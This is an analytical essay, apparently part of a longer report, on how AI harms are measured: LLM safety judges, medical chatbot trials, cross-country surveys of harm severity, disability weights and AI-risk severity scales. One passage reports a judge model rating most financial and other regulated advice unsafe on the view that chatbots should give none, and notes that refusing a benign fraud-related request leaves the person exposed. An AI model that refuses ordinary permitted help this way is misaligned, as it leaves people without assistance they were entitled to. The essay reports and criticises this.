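Human annotators are slow and expensive, so many evaluators ask a language model to grade answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested how far six such judges agree. The judges, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta, graded GPT-4o-mini's answers to about 350 queries, in English and in translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Most of the queries sought advice or a decision in fields such as finance, and 56 concerned violence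 and other obvious dangers. Each judge answered yes or no to six questions, including whether the answer was safe and whether it was culturally sensitive.

Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 across the six languages for whether answers about violence and similar dangers were safe. It was slightly below zero in every language for whether the advice was safe, although the judges gave matching labels 74% to 79% of the time.

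Those two results are compatible because most labels were the same. Suppose two judges each call nine answers in ten safe, choosing at random. They will both say "safe" 81% of the time and both say "unsafe" 1% of the time, so they will match in 82% of cases without reading the answers. A developer who reported 77% agreement between judges could therefore seriously mislead readers about the judges' reliability.

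The judges seem to have applied different rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give any advice in regulated fields. GPT-4o-mini, which was grading its own answers, gave each piece of advice the same safety verdict in every language. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one answer safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, though the English version lacked it too. The judges' agreement on the cultural sensitivity of answers about violence was no better than chance in any language. Judges sometimes assessed whether the answer mentioned the user's culture, and sometimes whether it stereotyped people.

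The study has no correct answers to compare the judges with, so it can't identify the best one. The published figures for advice in French and Farsi are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error. The overall pattern agrees with other evidence, though. Zhang and colleagues compared three stronger judges on 9,450 responses to openly harmful requests and found substantial agreement. AILuminate uses a panel trained on human labels, which should make it more consistent than off-the-shelf models. But the study's judges did worst on the kind of case covered by AILuminate's specialised advice category.

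### From the answer to the user

The labels in these experiments are judgements about text, not records of injuries such as burns or poisoning. The rates in DisaBench, for example, are rates of harmful answers. Refusals are no better as a measure of safety. Zhang and colleagues found that 45 of their 315 requests were benign or mostly harmless, including one from someone who wanted to stop criminals using their credit card. A model that refused that request would be scored as safe, even though the person would still be exposed to fraud.

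Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested people using language models, rather than the models alone, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, ten in all, and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The participants with a chatbot did not do well, even though language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. The researchers say people are better off with an online search or their own judgement.

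Part of the problem was in the conversations. In the 30 that the researchers read, participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), the researchers concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated interactions fail to predict the problems that human users introduce. For example, a person with a headache may not know to mention a stiff neck, which an exam question would include.

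The prediction failed to transfer because it didn't account for the user, even though the language, the country and the idea of harm could all have stayed the same. Newer models have since replaced the three in the trial. They may be better at asking for what a user has left out, but a licensing exam wouldn't measure that.

A smaller trial, reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, had the opposite result. Researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Medical training may well modify the effect of using a model, since medical students know which findings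 to type in and can recognise an implausible reply. But the trials also differed in their cases, models and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in results is due to training.

Even these trials don't measure harm. Bean and colleagues' participants were responding to invented scenarios, so a wrong choice injured nobody. People who are really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully, or panic and describe them worse. They might also ignore the chatbot and phone a relative. To estimate a rate of injuries, researchers would have to follow people with real symptoms and find out what happened to them.

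## Surveys of how people in different countries rank harms

DisaBench's annotators ranked twelve categories of harm in almost the same order, but there were only four annotators. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked a similar question of 1,696 people in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. If people everywhere ranked harms alike, an evaluator could use one country's ranking in another, even where the rates of harm differed.

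The respondents were adult Facebook users, about 200 in each country. The list of 66 kinds of harmful content came from an earlier analysis of platform rules and ran from child exploitation imagery to "engagement abuse", which mostly means clickbait. Each person saw a random half of the list and imagined coming across an example of each kind on Facebook, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects. They said how much they would fine whoever posted it, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content. They could give any number from zero up, and they also rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale. A harm's severity in a country is the average of its mean fine and its mean removal spending, after some adjustments.

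Facebook's research programme paid for the study and commented on its design, and Jiang took a job at the company after submitting the paper. But the data are public, and the paper argues against Facebook's practice of applying one set of rules worldwide.

### Agreement at the ends, disagreement in the middle

No two countries produced the same ranking. The rank correlation ranged from 0.63, between Egypt and Vietnam, to 0.89, between India and the Philippines. Roughly, this means that for two of the 66 harms picked at random, the rankings from Egypt and Vietnam would agree on which was worse about 73% of the time, and those from India and the Philippines about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One country's ranking is therefore a useful guide to another's, but a developer who relied on it would get the order of many pairs wrong.

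Jiang and colleagues sorted the countries into five clusters: Brazil with the United States, India with the Philippines, Vietnam with Indonesia, and Egypt and Turkey each alone. The clusters are loose enough that the United States agreed more closely with the Philippines (0.84) than Vietnam did with Indonesia (0.81), so a company couldn't safely write one set of rules per cluster.

For 18 of the 66 harms, the highest and lowest national ranks were at least 33 places apart, so one country put the harm in the top half of the list and another in the bottom half.

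| Gap in places | Kinds of content |
|---|---|
| 45 | Sexualisation of minors; depictions of self-injury |
| 43 | Adult sexual activity; marijuana sales; sexually explicit language |
| 41 | Sales of endangered species |
| 39 | Images of mutilated people; interrupting platform services; voter fraud; sexual solicitation |
| 38 | Coordination by criminal groups; propaganda by criminal groups; promotion of eating disorders |
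| 37 | Celebrating crime |
| 36 | Images of animal abuse; firearm sales |
| 35 | Graphic images of child abuse |
| 34 | Depictions of suicide |

The survey only partly supports the idea that no context could excuse material that sexualises children. Respondents across countries agreed that child exploitation was among the worst harms, but national rankings of the milder category, sexualising minors, were 45 places apart, with respondents in Vietnam and Indonesia ranking it comparatively low. A low rank doesn't imply approval, because someone can think that 50 things are worse than a post and still want the post removed.

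Countries agreed much more on which harms belonged at the top and bottom of the list. In every country, most of the six worst harms were on a mass scale, such as terrorism, and at least one was against a vulnerable group, such as children. Clickbait came last in six countries and second to last in Egypt and Vietnam. But even the rankings of broad topics varied between countries. The median rank of mass-scale harms, for example, was 15 in Egypt and 42 in Turkey.

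Some of this pattern follows from averaging. A harm can rank first on average only if every country puts it near the top, whereas countries can place a harm with a middling average much higher or lower. Chance also affects the middle ranks more, because the scores there are close together. Each harm received only about 100 ratings per country, so a few unusual answers could move a middle-ranked harm many places. The list of 18 therefore probably overstates the number of real disagreements, and the correlations probably understate how far the countries agree.

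### Pricing every harm in money

The researchers let people write any number because a five-point scale has a ceiling. When Americans rated how upsetting the content was on the five-point scale, they gave child exploitation imagery 4.68 and engagement abuse 2.48, so the worst harm scored 1.88 times as high as the mildest. Their free-number scores were about 258,600 and 17,500, a ratio of almost 15. In all eight countries, the free-number scores rose roughly exponentially from the mildest harm to the worst, while the five-point scores rose in nearly a straight line.

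This is decent evidence against treating severity levels 1 to 5 as evenly spaced. An evaluator who averages such levels probably gives the worst harms too little weight. But neither ratio is a good measure of how much worse one harm is than another. The 1.88 depends on how the five steps are numbered, and would be 2.49 if they ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. Relabelling severity levels can reverse a ranking for the same reason.

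The ratio of 15 depends on how Jiang and colleagues adjusted the answers. They first capped the highest 5% of them. Then they put each person's answers on a scale from 0 to 550,000:

rescaled answer = (answer − person's lowest answer) ÷ (person's highest answer − person's lowest answer) × 550,000

Suppose someone would set fines of $500 for the mildest post they saw, $600 for spam and $1,000 for child exploitation imagery. Rescaling turns these into scores of 0, 110,000 and 550,000, so the imagery goes from 1.67 times as much as spam to five times as much. This makes fines in Turkish lira comparable with fines in Indian rupees, but it also stretches everyone's answers over the same range, so fines from $99 to $100 end up as widely spread as fines from $1 to $1 million.

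The exponential curve also needs care because its shape depends on how the platforms divided up their rules. Its horizontal axis is a harm's place in the list, so splitting spam into ten categories would have kept the curve flat for longer before it climbed. From the mildest harm to the worst, the fitted curve rises about 2.7 times in India and 7.5 times in Vietnam, so identical rankings in two countries could still imply very different exchange rates between harms. For the United States, the fitted curve gives a ratio of only 6.6, less than half the ratio in the data.

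A more basic problem is that respondents could answer only with an amount of money. Someone who thinks no fine could be enough for child exploitation still had to write a number. If they wrote an enormous one, the cap would reduce it as an outlier, and the data would not show the view that one harm outranks any amount of another. The survey therefore can't show that people think harms share a common measure, because they had no way to say otherwise.

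Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such scores as a first step in allocating moderators, by working out how many cases of spam equal one case of child exploitation imagery, though they admit that this is reductive. By the American scores, removing 15 clickbait posts would do slightly more good than removing one image of child exploitation. Respondents judged one post at a time, so they were never asked about that exchange, and hardly any of them would accept it.

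Money may be an awkward measure of online harm. For a later survey, *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts*, Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues (2023) asked people how desirable they would find seven remedies for harassment. Removing the content ranked first, averaging 4.18 out of 5, and paying the victim ranked last, at 3.16.

### The same photograph in different places

That survey had 3,993 respondents in 13 countries and a group of Caribbean states. They imagined four kinds of harassment and rated each from 1 to 5 on psychological harm, personal safety, family reputation and whether it was sexual harassment. Sharing sexual photos without consent scored 4.20 on average, malicious rumours 3.42, malicious messages from fake accounts 3.20 and insults 2.93.

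Overall concern ranged from 3.98 in Colombia and 3.86 in India to 2.80 in Russia and 2.79 in the United States. Country predicted the ratings better than gender did. Women rated harm higher than men did, but Chinese men averaged 3.47, higher than American women at 2.99. Schoenebeck and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons between particular countries, because people in some places may answer more stoically than in others. The researchers also recruited participants through survey companies in most countries but by word of mouth in Mongolia and the Caribbean.

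The ratings are hard to interpret. For example, concern about family reputation scored 4.09 in India and 2.73 in the United States. Indians may value reputation more, or the same post may do more damage in India. The paper quotes a South Asian activist who said that just a photograph of a girl with a boy could cause serious trouble, and that such pictures had led to honour killings. Americans might be just as alarmed if they expected violence to follow.

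If the post does more damage in India, local customs are an effect modifier, like access to a pharmacist in the earlier example. A survey could distinguish greater damage from different values by describing what happened to the victim, not only what someone posted.

### Surveys about AI

The surveys of harmful content and harassment concern what people do to each other online. One of the largest surveys about AI itself is *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026). They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, matched to the national population by age and gender. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

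Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at over 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at under 53. The order of the occupations varied less between countries. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17.

Dong and colleagues also checked how much of the difference between countries was due to chance. They built 20 imaginary countries by drawing people at random from the whole sample. For the six occupations, the variance in average fear between these countries was 1.0 to 4.2, compared with 13.2 to 37.1 between the real ones. The national differences are clearly real but not enormous, since the real countries' averages were typically about four to six points from the overall average on a 100-point scale.

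To explain the fears, they also asked respondents how far each job needs eight traits, such as warmth and fairness, and how far AI could have them. Fear was about one point lower for each trait on which AI met the requirement. The number of traits on which AI met the requirement explained 40% of the variation in the national averages but only 0.4% of the variation in individual answers. A pattern that predicts a country's average fairly well may therefore be almost no help in predicting a particular citizen's answer. National wealth, religiosity and standard measures of culture such as individualism had no significant correlation with fear in any occupation.

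In *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues (2026) report only modest cultural differences in how people's judgements of AI's risks, benefits and ethics relate to one another. In late 2023, they surveyed 323 Arab adults from the Gulf states and 316 adults from the United Kingdom. The four scenarios involved cleaning robots and smart cars, and varied in how much the AI did alone and how serious its errors would be. In both groups, people who saw more risk had more ethical concerns, and expected benefits weakened that link when the stakes were high.

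The risk ratings themselves differ a good deal. They ran from 1 to 6:

| Scenario | United Kingdom | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, little automation | 2.60 | 3.42 |
| Low stakes, high automation | 2.63 | 3.35 |
| High stakes, little automation | 4.44 | 4.06 |
| High stakes, high automation | 5.16 | 4.26 |

Both groups put the scenarios in practically the same order, differing only on the two low-stakes ones, which are nearly tied. But the average rating rises by 2.56 from the first row to the last in the British sample and by only 0.84 in the Gulf sample. A regulator who required extra checks for anything rated above 4.3 would check both high-stakes systems using the British ratings and neither using the Gulf ratings. As with DisaBench's annotators, an evaluator could apply one group's ranking to the other, but not its threshold.

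Culture may not fully explain the differences between the two groups, because the British sample was 70% women with an average age of 41, while the Gulf sample was 54% women with an average age of 33. Rahman and colleagues based their conclusions on comparisons within each group, partly because the two groups might use rating scales differently.

People may also differ in how they weigh risk against benefit, as well as in how much risk they see. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China about 71 possible developments in AI. In the Chinese sample, perceived risk and perceived benefit had nearly equal weight in the overall judgement (0.46 and 0.48). In the German sample, benefit had about twice the weight of risk (0.72 and 0.34), even though the Germans were generally more cautious. Both were small convenience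 samples, so the figures are only suggestive.

### Disability weights

The best evidence for a common scale comes from public health. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, combines early death and illness in a single number:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + sum over conditions of (years lived with the condition × its disability weight)

A disability weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a loss as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that measures health losses, uses these weights to compare conditions as different as deafness and depression. Its 1996 weights came from a small group of health professionals. The weights for the 2010 study came instead from surveys of the public, reported in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012).

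Researchers interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people from 167 countries answered online. Each question described two people in everyday language and asked which was healthier. The statistical model places the two conditions far apart if nearly everyone chooses the same person, and close together if opinion is evenly split. Respondents did not have to give a price or a number for these questions.

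Each survey's values for 108 conditions had a correlation of 0.9 or higher with the values from all the surveys combined, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. These correlations are slightly inflated because the combined data included each survey. A direct comparison of two surveys avoids that problem, and the correlation was still 0.89 between the online respondents, who were mostly university-educated, and those on the Tanzanian island of Pemba, where over a third had no schooling. These results make it hard to argue that judgments of how severe an illness is depend mainly on culture.

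The weights also let evaluators compare deaths with disabilities. Suppose one medical assistant's bad advice causes a patient to die ten years early, and another's leaves five patients blind for ten years each. The death counts as 10 DALYs. Blindness has a weight of 0.195, so the five patients' blindness counts as 5 × 10 × 0.195 = 9.75 DALYs, which is almost the same harm. But the uncertainty interval for that weight runs from 0.132 to 0.272, so the total for blindness could be anywhere from 6.6 to 13.6 DALYs. An evaluator should therefore report that either assistant could have done more harm.

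Salomon and colleagues got this agreement partly by narrowing the question. They measured loss of health rather than loss of welfare, and expected health to be the more universal idea, since the same disability may reduce a person's welfare more in a country without disability insurance. This choice changed some weights drastically. The weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to 0.01, presumably because infertility can make people unhappy without making them less healthy.

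Asking who is "healthier" may also make disabilities seem less bad relative to illnesses. Treated paralysis from a spinal injury below the neck has a weight of 0.047, while chronic low back pain has a weight of 0.366, nearly eight times as much. Many people would describe a wheelchair user as healthy and someone in constant pain as unwell, but that doesn't mean they would rather be paralysed than in constant pain.

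Another criticism is that the model estimates how far apart two conditions are from how consistently people choose between them, but people can agree completely about a tiny difference. Almost everyone would say that a person with all their toes is healthier than an otherwise identical person who has lost one. Comparing each condition with many others reduces this distortion, but the method doesn't guarantee that a weight of 0.4 represents twice the health loss of a weight of 0.2.

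The comparison with death is the weakest part. Choosing the healthier of two living people can't show how bad either condition is compared with dying, so the researchers added questions that compared programmes for saving lives with programmes for preventing disease. They put these questions only to some of the online respondents, 93% of whom had higher education, and not to the households in Bangladesh or Tanzania. The agreement between countries therefore concerns how illnesses compare with each other, not with death.

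Later work hasn't fully fixed this. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* surveyed people in four European countries, but its questions about death proved unworkable. It instead placed its results on the 0-to-1 scale by regression, using 172 conditions it shared with the 2010 study. For the 2013 revision, Salomon and colleagues (2015) combined new surveys from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden with the 2010 data. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* uses weights based on population surveys in nine countries, none of them in the Eastern Mediterranean.

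Two sets of weights can be highly correlated and still differ greatly in size. A Japanese survey of 37,318 people, *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, found a high correlation with the 2013 weights, yet the weights for 55 of 226 conditions differed by more than a factor of two. Correlation mainly reflects whether the weights follow a similar pattern across conditions, but a health ministry that multiplies a weight by a million patients also needs the size of the weight to be right.

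The result that differs most from the others is from India. *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018* reports a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the global weights, although the two Indian states in the study agreed well with each other (0.82). The low correlation could reflect a real difference in values, but the questions probably differed too. The Indian study gives anaemia a single weight of about 0.5, whereas the 2010 study splits it into mild, moderate and severe forms with weights from 0.005 to 0.164. The Indian study also covered only about a dozen conditions, so a few changes in rank would lower the correlation considerably.

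Even with these faults, disability weights are much better than a committee's five levels for comparing injuries, because anyone can inspect the exchange rates and their margins of error. They would help the hospital that had to choose between two medical assistants earlier, if it knew what kinds of injury each one caused, but they wouldn't help with the 300 patients whose private questions leaked. Similarly, if a landlord's software wrongly rejects one of two equally healthy people, asking which of them is healthier won't reveal the harm. A broader question, such as whose life has gone worse, would cover both cases, but the answers would again depend on differences of circumstance and taste, which the narrower question avoided.

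### Perceived severity and harm suffered

All these surveys measure opinions about harms, and most respondents had probably never suffered the harms they were judging. Jiang and colleagues were surprised that Americans gave depictions of eating disorders a low rating. They note that someone who doesn't know what anorexia does to people may see only a thin person in the picture. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's point that victims may lack shared words for what has happened to them. Before people had the concept of stalking, a woman could hardly explain to a man why being followed was harmful, and a survey at that time would have ranked it low. The 66 categories have a similar gap. They come from the rules of mostly American companies, so a harm those companies never named couldn't appear in any country's ranking.

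People can also fear a harm before it occurs. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that most of the respondents who feared AI judges had never encountered one. Their fear may turn out to be justified, but it doesn't show that AI judges have wrongly convicted anyone.

Asking only people with direct experience doesn't fully solve the problem. Salomon and colleagues point out that people with a chronic condition often adapt to it and may then report a smaller loss than they suffered. People with a condition also know it far better than the others on the list. The public may exaggerate how miserable a disabled person's life is. Choosing whose judgement to use is a decision about values, and different choices produce different weights.

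National averages can hide differences within a country. *Disability weights for infectious diseases in four European countries* reports correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between countries, but only 0.89 to 0.94 between people with low and high incomes in the same country. Smaller groups give noisier results, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a ministry might have more reason to worry about whether its own country's weights fit its poorest citizens than about using another country's weights.

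Some minorities are missing from the data because Schoenebeck and colleagues left out questions about transgender and non-binary identity, which people in some of the countries couldn't safely answer. They also note that an Arab woman in the United States may face threats to her reputation that the low American average doesn't reflect.

A country's average rating of a harm can differ greatly from the rating given by the minority it affects. Suppose 5% of a country's people belong to an ethnic minority, and they rate a slur against them at 5 out of 5, while everyone else rates it at 2. The national average is 2.15. If everybody rates spam at 2.5, spam ranks as worse than the slur, and a developer who followed the ranking would test for spam first. In a sample of 200 people who each see half of the harms, only about five members of the minority would rate the slur.

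## Severity scales and legal thresholds that set deaths, money and rights side by side

Organisations that have to compare unlike harms usually write a table of severity levels or pick a legal threshold without first surveying the public. The numbers they choose determine the exchange rates between harms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a severity table to ask 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm 24 types of AI risk would do by 2030.

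The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 experts rated environmental harm and 163 rated lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments would take cost-effective ones.

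Without new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for power centralisation, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information. Precautions lowered every estimate, but five risks, including environmental harm and unemployment, stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

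Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk, not forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. The percentages also depend on what "catastrophic" means.

### Exchange rates in the severity table

The table has five rows and ten columns, one for each type of harm. Four columns are enough to show how it works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
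|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1M | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1M–$100M | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100M–$10B | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or mass surveillance |
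| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100B–$10T or more | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

"Casualties" at level 3 presumably means deaths, since level 2 already covers severe injuries.

The boundaries between levels give the clearest exchange rates. Level 3 starts at one death or $1 million, and level 4 starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both boundaries imply $1 million per death. Level 4 ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. The implied value of a life falls by 99% between the bottom and the top of level 4, then rises tenfold at the start of level 5. This was probably unintended. It happens because level 4 covers a ten-thousandfold range of deaths but only a hundredfold range of money.

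The table implies much less about how harms within the same level compare. It gives the same rating, level 3, to one death, 99 deaths, a loss of $1 million and a loss of $100 million. A rater who puts two harms at the same level is claiming only that both fall within the same wide band.

The tenfold rise at level 5 came from a late change. In the first version, catastrophic losses started at $10 billion, which would have kept the rate at $10,000 per death. After six experts tested the survey while thinking aloud, Saeri and colleagues raised the figure to $100 billion, because some estimates put existing damage above $10 billion and other work on global catastrophes starts at $100 billion or more. These reasons are sensible but concern only money, and the change multiplied the implied value of a life by ten without anyone reconsidering deaths. It also means that a loss of $50 billion now fits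 no level.

The scale also equates privacy breaches with deaths and money. At the boundary between levels 2 and 3, a breach affecting 1,000 people matches one death or $1 million. At the next boundary, a breach affecting a million people matches 100 deaths or $100 million. The implied cost of exposing one person's data therefore drops from $1,000 to $100, though one could defend this drop on the grounds that small breaches often involve more sensitive records.

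Harm to democratic norms has no numerical unit, so its ratio to deaths can't be calculated. Saeri and colleagues ask in their methods how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, to show how hard such judgements are. Their table nevertheless puts it beside 1 to 99 deaths. They also concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong beside 100 million deaths instead of one million, in which case the top of the democratic norms column would be wrong by a factor of 100.

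### When only the highest level counts

A risk can cause several types of harm at once. MIT FutureTech, the research group at MIT behind the study, explains on its page of results that experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached:

severity = max(level of harm 1, level of harm 2, …, level of harm 10)

Suppose one failure kills 50 people, and another kills 50 people, costs $50 million, exposes half a million people's records and keeps voters across a country from the polls. Under the rule, both are level 3, even though the second is worse on three types of harm and no better on any.

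The number of columns also affects the severity level. Property damage and financial loss have separate columns with the same dollar ranges. A disaster that destroys $60 million of buildings and causes $60 million of other losses stays at level 3, because neither figure reaches $100 million. If the scale had a single column for money, the losses would total $120 million and the disaster would rise to level 4.

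Taking the highest level has an advantage over averaging. A risk with one catastrophic harm and nine negligible ones would average 1.4, which makes it look minor, while the highest level is 5. An evaluator could break ties by comparing the second-highest levels, then the third-highest. But the rule and the tie-break both compare levels across columns, so they work only if level 3 for privacy is about as bad as level 3 for physical harm.

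The rule also makes the headline figures hard to interpret. A risk counts as catastrophic if it costs $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, even if it kills nobody. The experts gave one set of probabilities for each risk, not one for each type of harm, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they had deaths, money or rights in mind.

The experts' written comments show that some were thinking about money even when the risk concerned rights. One expert, rating unfair discrimination, predicted that it would be hard to keep its cost below $20 billion a year with modest precautions. That comes to $100 billion over five years, enough for a catastrophe in the financial column, whereas a catastrophe in the differential treatment column requires systemic oppression at global scale. Another expert asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against what would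 happen without AI. This expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that can delay transplants for some groups of patients, when the alternative might be a blood test that their insurance doesn't cover.

### Sorting risks without pricing them

Severity levels can be defended as a way of sorting harms. An emergency department may label both a broken hip and a high fever "urgent" without claiming that anyone would swap one for the other. Saeri and colleagues argue similarly that organisations have limited resources and must decide which risks to examine first, so they need a rubric that covers very different harms. The researchers used the best one they could find, and they say that agreeing on equivalent levels would take a separate Delphi study.

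This is a good defence of the table as a first filter. If experts think a risk could plausibly kill a million people or end democracy in several countries, somebody should look at it closely, whatever the exact exchange rate between those harms. The defence is weaker for two of the ways the study later uses the levels.

The study's list of the most severe risks uses average severity levels, and dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both score 3.49. Averaging treats the steps between levels as equal, but each financial level starts at least 100 times as high as the one before. A certain loss of $10 million and an even chance of losing $1,000 or $1 trillion both average level 3, although the expected loss is about 50,000 times larger in the second case. If level 5 counted as 50 instead of 5, dangerous capabilities would score 13.2 and competitive dynamics 11.0, because experts gave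 dangerous capabilities a higher chance of catastrophe. The study publishes those chances separately, and they are a better guide than the averages.

The other is to judge the results against a standard of acceptable risk. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary, states that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable" and require action. It cites two frameworks for this, both from American dam safety, where the main concern is loss of life. A 10% chance that a dam will drown a town is plainly intolerable, but whether a 10% chance of losing $100 billion worldwide is equally intolerable depends on how money compares with lives, a comparison the levels were supposed to avoid.

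The paper also compares its estimates with those from forecasting platforms and reports that they agree to within a factor of ten. One question it cites, from the forecasting site Metaculus, is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That threshold implies $200 million per death, 2,000 times the rate at the start of level 5. Because the two sets of forecasts define disaster so differently, their agreement is weak evidence for the paper's estimates.

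### How the scale came to compare unlike harms

The table grew out of a framework that was more cautious about comparing harms, published in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The framework separates tangible harms, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible ones, such as a violation of privacy, because reasonable people often disagree about whether an intangible harm has happened. Hoffmann and Frase left severity for a future version.

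Simon Mylius then added severity levels so that a language model could rate reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused or nearly caused harm. Mylius (2025) says in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the levels are not meant to be equivalent across categories. Level 3 for privacy is worse than level 2 for privacy, but not necessarily as bad as level 3 for physical harm. Saeri and colleagues adapted the same levels but told experts to take the highest one across all ten columns, which treats ten separate scales as one.

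MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* still uses the scale to rate incidents. The tracker now has 13 categories, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. A language model rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic in every category. The ratings stay separate, so a reader can look up the most serious privacy incidents without deciding how privacy compares with injury. DisaBench's annotators similarly kept urgency, legal consequences and personal harm apart. The tracker doesn't capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses, because it rates one incident at a time.

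One view of the data partly undoes this separation by counting, for each year, the incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories at once. An incident that scores moderately on property and money counts the same as one that scores moderately on injury and civil rights. This is less dangerous than a weighted total because the view also lists the incidents, and anyone can open them.

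The ratings are uncertain. Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's, with more disagreement on qualitative categories such as rights than on deaths or dollars. On a five-point scale, a two-point error can make a small breach count as a national one. According to the current tracker page, the model now agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the supporting article hasn't appeared.

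### An index built from ranks

If distances between severity levels mean nothing, an evaluator might try to use only their order. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose an index that does this and apply it to 816 annotations of AI incidents. They rank harm to nine groups from least to most severe: artists, data subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. They call this ranking illustrative and let users of the index substitute their own.

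For each category of harm, the index, AIH, is the area under a curve. The horizontal axis shows the cumulative share of cases, starting with the lowest-ranked group, and the vertical axis shows the group's rank divided by nine. A group with rank k adds a strip as wide as its share of cases, with an average height of (k − ½) ÷ 9. Adding the strips gives:

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ 9

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2. Physical and psychological harms scored 0.73, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51.

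The index is an average of ranks, so it treats the groups as evenly spaced. Vei and colleagues say it depends only on the order of the groups, which is true only in the sense that people using the index enter no other numbers. Suppose one category of harm affects only users (rank 6), while another affects artists (rank 1) half the time and the general public (rank 9) half the time. The averages are 6 and 5, so the first category looks worse. If harm to the public were scored 20 instead of 9, the second would average 10.5 and look much worse, although the order of the groups hadn't changed.

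The ranks also depend on who suffers a harm, regardless of how much they suffer, so an artist's death would count as 1 and a nuisance to the general public as 9. Political harms can outrank physical ones by such a margin because their victims are mostly the general public, which the illustrative ranking puts at the top.

Vei and colleagues tested how changing the ranking of groups affects the index. The categories stayed in almost the same order after up to five random swaps between neighbouring groups, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, so the index is stable among people who mostly agree about whose harm matters most. But the scores for political and physical harms each ranged from 0.13 to 0.86 between the least and most favourable orders of the groups. Reversing the whole ranking replaces every score with one minus that score, so political harms would drop from first place to last.

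As a second check, they report that their measure correlates strongly with an older one, the Criticality Index. But they also prove that each measure is a linear function of the other, so the correlation was certain before they collected any data.

### Deaths and dollars in California and New York

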